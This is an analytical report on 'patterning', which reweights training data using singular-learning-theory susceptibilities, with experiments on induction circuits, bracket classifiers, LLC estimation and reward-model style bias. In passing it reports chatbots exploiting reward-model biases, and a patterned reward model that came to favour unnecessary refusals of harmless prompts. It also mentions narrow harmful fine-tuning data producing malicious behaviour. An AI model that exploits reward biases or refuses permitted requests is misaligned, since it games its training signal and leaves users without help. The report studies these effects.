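Suppose the researcher wants to raise both averages by 1, so the target is (1, 1). Only sample 1 affects the first observable, which rises by 2 for each unit of weight added, so sample 1 needs half a unit. The second observable rises by 1 for each unit of weight added to sample 2, so sample 2 needs a full unit. Sample 3 affects neither observable, so its weight doesn't need to change. The solution is dh = (0.5, 1, 0). If every sample began with a weight of 1, the new weights would be 1.5, 2 and 1.

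The weakly coupled sample gets the larger change, which can be a problem. If the susceptibility were 0.01 instead of 1, the calculation would call for 100 extra units of sample 2, far more than a small change. Estimation error would also matter much more. If the measured value were 0.01 but the true value were 0.02, the change would have twice the intended effect, and if the true value were zero, it would have no effect.

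Wang and colleagues, drawing on Elliott and Murfet's primer, warn that a good estimate of χ may not give a good estimate of its pseudoinverse. A standard remedy, ridge regularisation, penalises large changes. With a penalty of 1, the solution to the example becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0), which raises the averages by 0.8 and 0.5. With the same penalty, if the second susceptibility is 0.01, sample 2 gets about 0.01 extra units instead of 100. The second observable then barely moves, but the researcher avoids making a very large change based on an unreliable number.

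In a realistic matrix, each sample affects several observables. Wang and Murfet therefore decompose χ into pairs, each consisting of a pattern in the data and the combination of observables that responds to it. Each pair has a coupling strength, which plays the same role as the 2 and the 1 in the example. If the target is exactly one of these combinations, the solution is to reweight the data along its paired pattern.

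### Making a circuit form sooner, or not at all

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used the pair that Baker and colleagues had linked to the induction circuit. They measured how strongly each training token belonged to its data pattern and trained new copies of the two-layer language model. Tokens strongly tied to the circuit counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss. Tokens on the opposite side of the pattern kept their normal weight, and those in between got intermediate weights. This simplifies the exact solution, which would also have reweighted tokens on the opposite side.

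They trained four models at each setting and tracked two standard scores for attention heads. One measures how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the other measures how much it attends to the previous token.

| Weight on induction tokens | What happened to the circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Induction heads almost entirely failed to form |
| 1 | One head formed in most models, and two in some |
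| 2 | The circuit formed sooner and scored higher |
| 4 | The circuit formed sooner and scored higher, often with three heads |

With a weight of 0, the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were also about a tenth of those in the normally trained models. The intervention wasn't perfectly targeted, since it also somewhat changed susceptibilities to word endings, parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

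The result is good evidence that these tokens drive the circuit's formation, but weaker evidence that finding them requires susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues define an induction pattern as a pair of tokens that repeats within a passage, where the second token follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general. A short program could search for such pairs directly. None of Wang and Murfet's four settings tested this simpler rule, so the experiment can't show how much the susceptibilities added.

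In an appendix, Wang and Murfet compare the loss of one model from each setting on the original, unweighted distribution of text. The two models that formed the circuit sooner did worse than the model trained with normal weights, which had the lowest loss. The model whose induction tokens had no weight had the highest. Most of the loss curves separated at about the time when the circuit normally forms, but the curve for the fourfold weight separated earlier.

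Wang and Murfet had expected the normal model to do best, because it trained on exactly the mixture of text used in the test and the others did not. Giving some tokens four times their usual weight makes the rest count for relatively less, so the model gets worse at predicting them. With only one model per setting, a small difference in loss could be due to chance, but the comparison shows no sign that a faster circuit made training more efficient.

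This counts against the most obvious route to spillover, in which a developer speeds up a useful circuit and gets a better model for the same compute. But a developer might still want one ability enough to accept a slightly worse overall loss. It might also apply the extra weight only until the circuit starts to form, then return to the original data. Wang and Murfet suggest that this might be sufficient, as a way to save computation, but they didn't test it. In their experiment, the altered weights stayed in place throughout training.

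The measurements also took far more computation than the training. Wang and Murfet count one full training run as 15 million forward passes (a forward pass is one calculation of the model's output on a sequence). Measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many, because they had to process about 400,000 sequences at 1,200 samples of the weights for each of the 16 heads. Those sequences were enough for only about 4,000 training steps, so Wang and Murfet reused them to train for about 20,000.

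Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow, because training compute grows with the square of model size when size and data are well balanced, while the compute needed to measure a checkpoint grows in proportion to size. This is true if the number of tokens to measure stays fixed. But if every training token needs its own weight, that number grows with the dataset, and measurement still takes many times as much compute as training. Wang and Murfet propose training a second model to predict susceptibilities, so that they would need to measure only some of the tokens.

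In two simpler tests in the same paper, Wang and Murfet changed the training data by hand. A plot of the original model's susceptibilities, arranged by similarity, included a fin-shaped group of long runs of spaces. They shortened these runs in the training text, and the fin lost its shape. They then replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared for brackets. The tests show that susceptibilities respond to changes in the data in an understandable way, which patterning requires, but neither test involved solving for the change.

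### Choosing between two rules

In the second experiment, the network had to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested. `(())()` is correct, while `))((` has the right number of each bracket but in the wrong order. The training data left out all sequences of this second kind, so a network could score perfectly on it either by checking the nesting or by checking only that there were equal numbers of each bracket. Testing the network on the excluded sequences shows which rule it has learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

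Both rules reach essentially zero loss on the training data, so the posterior should favour whichever has the lower LLC. A researcher should therefore be able to encourage nesting by giving more weight to samples that raise the counting solution's LLC more than the nesting solution's. Solving the patterning equation leads to almost the same weighting. If the two solutions' lists of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and of equal overall size, each sample's change in weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

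Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training samples on 30 models that Li and colleagues (2025) had trained on this task. They compared the three models that did best on the excluded sequences with the three that did worst. The samples that most raised the LLC of the nesting models, relative to the counting models, looked "almost nested". They would have been correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. The samples at the other extreme were "almost equal", such as `))((((`. Their two bracket counts differ by two, and the running total spends at least as long below zero as above it.

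The researchers then wrote programs to generate more sequences of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrect sequences in the training data. They had used the equation to find a few extreme samples, not to set the weights of the final datasets, and had worked out for themselves what those samples had in common. They also set aside some equally extreme samples that they couldn't interpret. Both rules classify all of the added sequences correctly, so the new data gave a network no direct indication of which rule to use.

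Wang and Murfet first checked, in 15 of the existing models, whether the datasets changed the LLC as intended. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset, including the original.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" samples | Higher for nesting models | Higher for nesting models, with little change for counting models | 0.004 |
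| More "almost equal" samples | Higher for counting models | Lower for both, especially nesting models | 0.497 |

With the first altered dataset, the LLC rose only for the nesting solution and all 100 new models learned to count, as planned. A method that only added noise to training would be very unlikely to have this effect, because the original data had produced a mixture of the two rules.

The second dataset increased the number of models that learned nesting, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet had designed it to make the counting solution more complex, yet that solution's LLC fell. The nesting solution's LLC fell further, so the gap between them still moved in the intended direction. This outcome agrees with SLT's claim that the posterior prefers a lower LLC. It counts against the susceptibility calculation, which got the sign of the change in the counting solution's LLC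 wrong. With only two possible rules, a flawed calculation could have pushed the models in the right direction by luck.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction failed because they changed the data much more than the small amounts the theory describes. The added sequences, with four copies of each, made up roughly a third of the dataset. They attribute the difference in strength between the two interventions to rarity. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 500 are "almost nested" and 3,700 are "almost equal", so adding more of the rarer type changes the data more. A useful further test would add near-misses chosen without susceptibilities, since many kinds of difficult examples might shift the balance between the rules.

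A developer would normally want the model to check nesting, which is the intended task, but the method only raised average accuracy on the excluded sequences to about one half. It was much more reliable at producing models that had learned the wrong rule. Wang and Murfet also needed trained examples of both solutions to calculate the susceptibilities. A company whose only model has learned a bad shortcut would have no example of the better solution to measure, unless it could find one by training many smaller models.

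### How far the linear approximation extends

Patterning assumes that a model's response is proportional to the change in its data, but any change large enough to be useful may be too large for this to hold. Dropping a token or counting it four times is not a small change. In the induction experiment, the circuit only had to respond in the right direction, and Wang and Murfet made no precise prediction of how much sooner it would form. In the bracket experiment, they needed to predict the signs of two changes in the LLC and got one wrong.

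The later experiment on a reward model, a much larger network, also went well outside the range where the approximation is reliable. Wang and colleagues say the theory gives a direction for the reweighting, and they treat the strength as a setting to tune. They say the direction stayed useful for large changes in their experiments, but that the theory doesn't guarantee this. A trainer would therefore have to retrain with several strengths and compare the results. This is still easier than searching blindly through possible weights for thousands of samples, but harder than the equation suggests.

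Susceptibilities describe how the posterior near a finished model would respond to different data, but Wang and Murfet applied the results to new models that started from random weights and might never have come near the original solution. This step relies on the conjectured link between SGD and the posterior. Their success with the induction circuit gives the conjecture some support, although even without SLT, one would expect a model to learn a pattern sooner if the pattern counts for more in its training.

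### Adjusting the data during a run

The researchers ran the two experiments on what Wang and Murfet's summary for the ICML conference calls "two small networks", and in both they fixed the data before training began. They hope to develop an online version, in which a trainer would measure susceptibilities at a checkpoint, adjust the data, continue training, and measure again. This would keep each change small, which should make the linear approximation more accurate.

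Neither experiment demonstrated this, and it would take a lot of computation. Wang and Murfet's standard map of a single checkpoint takes about 40 million forward passes, nearly three times as many as their language model's whole training run. Making ten such maps would multiply the total computation by almost 28. Wang and Murfet think the adjustments might be needed only in short critical periods, and might follow a logarithmic schedule, with frequent changes early on and fewer later.

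A harder problem is that a network may not respond to a pattern until it has begun to learn it. Gordon and colleagues expect its response to be close to zero before any structure for the pattern exists, and to grow as the structure forms. Early in a run, when changing the data could have the greatest effect, the relevant susceptibilities might therefore be too small to measure accurately. The pseudoinverse would then produce huge changes to the data based mostly on noise, or a regularised version would produce almost no change. Wang and Murfet avoided this difficulty by measuring a model that already had the circuit. To encourage a structure that no existing model has, a trainer would need some other way to find which data produces it.

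## What the first uses on larger models show

Wang and Murfet sped up the induction circuit in a language model with about 3.4 million weights. Published LLC estimates now cover models two thousand times that size, and in September 2026 Wang and colleagues reported using patterning on a reward model with 9 billion weights. It is still unclear what the LLC estimates measure at this scale. The patterning experiment had a large, repeatable effect on which cues the model relied on, but a much smaller effect on how often it was right.

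### LLC estimates with billions of weights

In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had extended LLC estimation to models with billions of weights, which settled its main doubts about whether the method was practical. It had worried that larger models would need far more samples, but a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it, although sampling takes more memory. Timaeus cited no paper for these claims at the time.

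Consistent measurements can still be wrong, because several chains with the same poor settings may give the same wrong number. Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model, which they could measure directly.

A simple way to compress a model is to round its weights to a limited set of values. Coarser rounding saves more memory but eventually damages the model. If the LLC is low, the weights can change more before the loss rises, so the model should tolerate coarser rounding. In Urdshals and colleagues' theory, each halving of the acceptable rise in loss requires about λ/d more bits of precision per weight, where λ is the LLC and d is the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights and an LLC of 100 million, that would be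 a tenth of a bit per weight.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of public language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and checkpoints saved throughout training. At each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision a checkpoint needed rose almost linearly with its estimated LLC. The fits in their main comparison had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect line.

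This is good evidence that the estimates for large models aren't just noise. But the LLC and the required precision both rose during training, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither depends on the other. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The comparison doesn't test the scale of the estimates, since a method that always gave half the true LLC would produce an equally straight line. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

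Timaeus had proposed the project to study how easily someone could steal a model's weights, since weights that compress well are easier to steal. AI companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run. But a company can find out how far a model will compress by compressing it and measuring the loss, as Urdshals and colleagues had to do for their comparison, so it has little reason to estimate the LLC as well.

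### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

The compression test applies to a model as a whole. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether this kind of measurement can also be used to identify the parts of a model that do a particular job. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, completes strings of nested brackets.

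They first found the circuit without measuring any geometry, by disabling attention heads and MLPs (the other main type of component in a transformer) and tracing the effects. This led them to 26 of the model's 144 components. As a check, they erased the information about which brackets were still open from the components that maintain it. The model's accuracy at choosing the closing bracket fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing the same amount of random information made almost no difference.

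Ji and colleagues then found that, under standard settings, the usual sampler, SGLD, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they strengthened the pull towards the trained model enough to prevent this, the samples reflected the pull and almost nothing of the loss.

They therefore kept their own samples inside a region where the predictions hardly changed. The loss there was very nearly a simple bowl, so estimating the LLC of a component amounted to counting the directions in which the bowl was steep enough to matter at a chosen resolution. The correction for any other shape was typically 0.03% of the estimate, so almost all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without SLT.

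The count also kept growing as the resolution became finer, because the directions ranged from steep to almost flat with no gap. This resembles Vaintrob's objection that trained networks have no clear division between terms that matter and terms that don't. Researchers can still compare counts made at the same resolution, but no single count is the component's true complexity.

At 154 checkpoints, Ji and colleagues compared three measures with each component's importance, meaning how much the model's predictions changed when they removed it. The table gives median correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after adjustment for factors such as the model's loss.

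| Measure | Correlation with the component's own importance | Correlation with the importance of a typical component |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions (closest to the LLC) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to slightly scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature mostly followed a model-wide trend. The number of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but its correlation with importance was only 0.09 for components inside the bracket circuit, where a trainer would most want it to work, compared with 0.47 for those outside. As the circuit grew, its components had larger effects along directions that the task already constrained, so the count hardly changed. Sensitivity to scaling did far better, but measuring it is close to a milder version of removing the component, and a trainer could calculate it without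 SLT.

Although the standard sampler strayed, its estimates rose over the whole of training along with a measure of how well the model tracked the distance to the last unmatched bracket. But changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, and an alarm would have to rely on those changes.

The experiment covered one model and one artificial task. The correlation between LLC estimates and importance at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, where Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit. For now, the case for using the LLC to monitor large models is weaker than the results from small transformers suggested.

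### Reward models and style bias

Patterning uses the same kind of sampling for a different purpose, and its first large test involved a reward model. A reward model gives a numerical score to a chatbot's answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction about which answer is better:

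P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores two points more than B, the model gives A an 88% chance of being the better answer. Its loss on the pair is 0.13 if A was marked as better and 2.13 if B was.

Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that the longer answer is preferred 56–63% of the time in public preference datasets. Reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong link between length and score. Many also give higher scores to answers with lists, emojis and heavy formatting, and chatbots learn to exploit these biases.

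RM-Bench, a public test with 1,327 prompts, measures the problem by separating style from correctness. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. This gives nine pairings per prompt. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy split, the two answers have the same style in the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in the Hard split. A model that rewards style will therefore tend to score the incorrect answer higher in the Hard split.

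Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on Skywork, a public set of preference pairs. The resulting reward model scored 87.6% on the Easy split, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where random guessing would score about 50%.

### From a biased model to reweighted data

To reduce this bias, Wang and colleagues kept the same preference pairs and changed how much each one counted:

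1. They trained the reward model in the normal way.
2. They ran four SGLD chains from the trained model and took 100 samples from each. At every sample, they recorded the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs and on the RM-Bench splits.
3. They calculated the susceptibility of each split's loss to each training pair, chose a target, and solved the patterning equation for one data weight per pair.
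4. They trained a new reward model from the original Gemma model on the reweighted pairs.

Their simpler target used the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard as its three observables. They asked for changes in the proportions +2, −1 and −2, which means a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on the other two. They wanted the model to do worse on Easy because a model that ignores style can't use it to find the correct answer.

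Most data weights stayed fairly close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.56, but 5.3% were negative. A negative weight means the model should unlearn that pair. Wang and colleagues approximated this by swapping the labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. The swap pushes the model in the intended direction but with a different strength. If the model scores the originally preferred answer two points higher than the other, the push is about 7.4 times as strong as the equation specifies. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a better method.

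The sampler problem that Ji and colleagues found probably takes a different form here. Their standard sampler used a localisation strength between 0.012 and 0.1, while Wang and colleagues used 50,000, which should keep each weight within roughly 0.004 of its trained value. The samples are therefore unlikely to have strayed far, but with such strong localisation, the loss may have had little influence on them. If so, the covariance of two losses would be roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients, which a trainer can calculate without sampling. The reweighting could still work, but SLT would explain less of its success.

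### Results on the 9-billion-weight model

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. They also tried a finer target with 15 observables, one for each combination of split and prompt category. The categories are chat, code, maths, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmless requests that it should answer. The last column gives the results reported for SteerRM, the closest published alternative, on a different reward model.

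| Test | Ordinary training | Three observables | Fifteen observables | SteerRM (change only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% (−14.0) | 82.0% (−5.6) | −5.5 |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% (−1.5) | 71.2% (+0.6) | −0.2 |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% (+14.2) | 52.6% (+10.2) | +10.3 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% (−0.4) | 68.6% (+1.7) | +1.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% (−1.4) | 73.1% (−4.3) | not reported |

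The gains on Hard are much too large to be chance, since each has a standard error of 1.2 points. With three observables, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. A gentler version of the three-observable target raised the Hard score by 9.2 points, with no clear effect on overall accuracy or on the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

Results differed greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. With three observables, accuracy on Hard chat prompts rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, almost exactly the new Easy score, so the bias in that category had nearly disappeared. Accuracy on Hard maths prompts rose from 21.4% to 35.2%. On code it barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%, and the finer target did little better.

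SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2026, uses sparse autoencoders to find the features inside a reward model that respond to formatting, then suppresses them while the model runs, so the model needs no retraining. In the main test, the largest gain among six reward models was 10.3 points. When Sun and colleagues used examples from RM-Bench to find the features, the largest gain was 13.2 points. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench to construct their data weights. Both SteerRM results come from reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, so they don't establish which method is better. They do suggest that patterning achieved about as much as a method that takes much less compute to apply, provided someone has already trained the autoencoders.

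Neither test was fully independent of the method. The losses that defined the target came from RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing targets and strengths. The fall on RewardBench 2 is still informative, because any bias from those choices should have made the result look better.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a simpler rule would have worked. The data weights tended to be lower when the preferred answer was longer, but the correlation was only −0.23, so length accounted for about 5% of the variation in the weights. The researchers then set data weights from length alone, with a similar overall spread. In a single run, Easy fell to 46.3% and Hard rose to 72.0%, which replaced a bias towards long answers with one towards short answers, and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. This rules out a crude length rule at that strength, but the researchers acknowledge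 that a weaker one might have given a good balance. They tuned the strength of patterning but not of the length rule.

### A side effect and its cause

The three-observable target badly hurt performance on one category of RM-Bench prompts, those that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer them. On the Easy version of these prompts, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The reward model had begun to favour unnecessary refusals, a change barely visible in overall accuracy.

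Wang and colleagues suspected that the method had treated helpful answers as length bias, since a real answer is usually much longer than a refusal. They searched the training data for pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average data weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter of the pairs had negative weights, so their swapped labels trained the model to prefer the refusal.

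They tested the explanation by setting the weights of these pairs, fewer than 3% of the training pairs, back to 1 and retraining with five seeds. The gain on Hard was as large as before, but accuracy on the affected prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, so these pairs had caused about two-thirds of the drop.

This ability to trace a fault to specific data may be as valuable to a developer as the debiasing. Like Anthropic and Meta in the earlier cases, Wang and colleagues discovered the damage only by testing, and they needed a good guess about which pairs to examine. But each pair already had a data weight, so they could check the guess before training the model again.

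The finer target prevented most of this damage by including the affected prompts among its observables, and accuracy on their Easy version fell by only 1.7 points. But it also caused a larger fall on RewardBench 2. Patterning protects the abilities a developer includes in the target, and the developer may not know which others to include.

### Using the data weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, among Nvidia's most powerful. Wang and colleagues also had to retrain the model in full for every target and for the trials they used to choose the targets. If training on a pair takes three times as much computation as measuring its loss, because training also requires gradients, the 400 loss measurements per pair took about 130 times as much computation as training the reward model once.

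The compute needed to calculate data weights would matter less if the same weights worked for many models. Wang and colleagues used the weights they calculated on the 9B model, unchanged, to train reward models from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Hard, three observables | RewardBench 2, three observables | Hard, fifteen observables | RewardBench 2, fifteen observables |
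|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the data weights) | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The most important result for spillover is that, with three observables, the 27B model gained almost as much as the 9B model, though nobody had measured any susceptibilities on it. muP was also worth using because it let people carry settings from a small model to a large one. DoReMi had already used a small model to choose data weights for a larger one, but only for broad categories of text. This experiment showed that weights for individual training pairs can carry over too, at least within one family of models.

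Transfer to Llama was much weaker. Llama's gains on Hard are less than twice their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. With fifteen observables, the Llama model had the full loss on RewardBench 2 with very little benefit. Wang and colleagues interpret the transfer within the Gemma family as a sign that the data weights capture something about the data itself. But the weights also seem to depend partly on how Gemma models respond to the data, since otherwise they should have helped Llama too, whose reward model started with a similar bias.

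The increase in size was also small. The 27B model is three times as large as the 9B model, while Yang and colleagues used muP to transfer settings from a proxy to a model more than 160 times as large. Patterning would need a similar jump for measurement to take little compute relative to training. With 400 measurements per example, the measured model would have to be about 130 times smaller than the final one for measurement to take as much compute as a single training run. To match the 7% that muP tuning took in the GPT-3 test, it would have to be about 1,900 times smaller. Taking fewer samples or measuring only some of the data would reduce these figures, but Wang and colleagues didn't test how far a developer could reduce either.

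### How much the models improved

A reward model that ignored style completely, but judged content no better than before, would score about 70.6% on all three splits. Removing the style bias could therefore raise the original model's overall accuracy by at most 3.7 points. The finer target gained 1.7 of those points, and the simpler one gained none. The Normal split is the best measure of whether the model can recognise a correct answer, because style doesn't help there. Neither target changed the score on that split by more than 1.5 points. Patterning made the reward model rely less on style without making it noticeably better at judging content. Reward models trained on much larger curated datasets score far higher.

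A developer might still want this change. Users dislike padded answers, and a reward model that is harder to exploit could produce a better chatbot. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot using their reward models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

The experiment also used fine-tuning, with a dataset small enough to measure every pair 400 times. A pretraining corpus can contain tens of trillions of tokens, and measuring each one this way would multiply the largest cost in AI development. A company is therefore more likely to try patterning first in post-training, where Resolution also hopes to have an effect soon.

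All of this evidence comes from attempts to remove a bias, and none of the three targets with full results was to improve performance on every split. One large group of training pairs, from a source called magpie_ultra, tended to lower the loss on most parts of RM-Bench. With these targets, the calculation gave the group less weight because it helped Easy prompts more than Hard ones. A developer who wanted a more accurate reward model could use the same susceptibilities with a target of lowering all three losses, and the calculation might then favour the same pairs. This experiment would only require solving the equation again and doing another training run, with no new measurements, and it would test for spillover much more directly.

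## Whether training teams would choose these methods, and for what

A developer could use patterning to make a reward model more accurate instead of less biased, but would have little reason to unless patterning worked better than other ways of choosing data. Statisticians have estimated the effects of individual data points since the 1970s, and AI companies already select training data by trial and error. Several groups have also started using interpretability to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, which takes far less computation than estimating susceptibilities.

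### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The slope of the example's loss gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The curvature of the overall loss determines how far they move, with less movement in directions where the curvature is high. Multiplying this movement by the slope of the observable, the quantity the researcher wants to predict, gives the estimated change in that quantity.

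With a single weight, the influence is minus the product of the two slopes, divided by the curvature. If the slopes are 2 and 3 and the curvature is 100, the influence is −6/100. The formula fails when the curvature is zero, as it is in many directions in a degenerate network. Researchers get around this by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature. With damping of 10, the influence in this example is −6/110.

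*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the division with sampling. The method draws weights near the trained model and calculates the negative covariance between the example's loss and the observable. In the one-weight example, with a localisation strength of 10, the samples have a variance of 1/110, so the result is again −6/110. The two methods agree here because the loss is quadratic. For other loss shapes, the samples also reflect features that curvature misses.

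This is almost the formula for a susceptibility, except that a susceptibility takes the extra weight away from the rest of the data, while the Bayesian influence function just adds it. The experiments by Kreer and colleagues are therefore the closest thing to a direct comparison of susceptibilities with an established method, at least when the observable is a loss.

Kreer and colleagues trained image classifiers with about 2 million weights on many random subsets of a dataset, then checked how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian version did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation that estimates the curvature layer by layer, and both did better than comparing the gradients of two examples. But EK-FAC was around five times faster. It was also more accurate when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model. They attribute this accuracy gap to the difficulty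 of sampling in language models.

The sampled version was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models in the comparison, but nobody checked the predictions in the same way there, because retraining models of that size many times would have taken too much compute. The workload also favoured sampling. EK-FAC needs a lot of computation up front, which is worthwhile only when researchers want many scores, and this test involved just 400 training sequences and 18 queries.

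Patterning a reward model is a different workload, with tens of thousands of training pairs and only a few observables. According to the paper's formulas for computation, EK-FAC calculates one gradient for each combination of training example and query. If a gradient takes as much computation as three loss measurements, scoring a pair against three benchmark losses would take the equivalent of about nine measurements, whereas Wang and colleagues used 400. EK-FAC's initial computation could offset some of this saving on a model with 9 billion weights, but it would still be worth filling the patterning matrix with EK-FAC scores, solving for the same target, and checking whether the retrained model was any worse. Wang and colleagues instead compared patterning with a length rule and with SteerRM's published results.

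Sampling is better suited than EK-FAC to finding structure in individual tokens. One set of samples gives the influence of every token on every other, whereas EK-FAC needs a separate pass for each token. Kreer and colleagues also point out that EK-FAC leaves out parts of a language model, including its normalisation layers, while sampling works with any differentiable architecture. A team studying how a circuit forms might therefore choose susceptibilities, though a team that only wants to know which examples improve a benchmark has less reason to.

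### Selecting data for a benchmark

Teams usually improve a reward model by collecting more preference pairs and discarding the bad ones. Wang and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues (2026), who used people and AI models to select 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. That is about 350 times as many pairs as the patterning experiment used.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
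|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterned with fifteen observables | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, 0.6 billion weights | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, 8 billion weights (Llama 3.1) | 86.5% | 92.8% |

The smallest of Liu and colleagues' models has a fifteenth as many weights as the patterned model but scores higher on both measures. The comparison is unfair to patterning, which worked with a fixed dataset, and good preference data is expensive. Wang and colleagues present patterning as a step developers could take after curating their data. But a company deciding how to spend its next million dollars would find much better evidence for buying data than for patterning.

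Other researchers have already used influence functions to improve reward models. According to Wang and colleagues, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) raised a reward model's accuracy by removing preference pairs with harmful influence, and Min and colleagues (2025) used influence to detect biases among the people who label the pairs. DORM (2025) learns weights for preference data to reduce the effect of noisy labels, but it gives one weight to each dataset. Earlier methods such as DoReMi (2023) and MATES (2024) were applied to pretraining data, which MATES selected using influence estimates.

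Wang and colleagues distinguish patterning from most influence-based work in two ways. Patterning targets averages over the posterior instead of losses on particular validation examples, and it gives every training example its own weight instead of keeping some and dropping the rest. The weights come from solving the patterning equation, a step researchers could also apply to scores from ordinary influence functions.

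### Interpretability methods outside SLT

An influence function can respond to incidental features of a benchmark query. If the query is a violent answer that mentions privacy law, the function may pick out training examples about law. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring influence on a concept. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery, then estimates how much each training example would strengthen it.

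They also derive faster approximations. These ignore curvature and the details of how the weights affect the model's activity, so the score depends on the activity alone. One of them, projection difference, compares the trait's strength in the training answer with its strength in the answer the model would have given. The simplest, the vector filter, measures the trait's strength only in the training answer. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples, excluding the curvature calculation that the two slower methods need beforehand.

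| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

At that speed, the vector filter would score a dataset as large as Wang and colleagues' in about 70 minutes. Estimating the susceptibilities took them about 2,000 processor-hours. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware were different, but the gap is very large.

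Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave maliciously in general. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, Concept Influence reduced malicious behaviour more than classical influence functions did on all four datasets. The fast methods did well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour in question, but became unreliable when those examples were mistakes in maths problems, and the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. The baseline throughout was the classical influence function, so the experiments don't show how susceptibilities would compare.

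One result from this safety project is also relevant to efficiency. Kowal and colleagues applied the vector filter to a public set of human-written conversations and kept the 5% of examples least associated with malice. A model trained on this subset followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its malice score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the other model. The filter may not explain the instruction-following result, since a random 5% might also teach a model to follow instructions. But a developer who can match full performance with a twentieth of the data saves most of that training run's cost.

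Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, works on the same problem for preference data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting what a model will learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers pass both answers through a model, use a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into concepts, and test which concepts appear significantly more often in either the preferred or the rejected answers. They use those concepts as their predictions.

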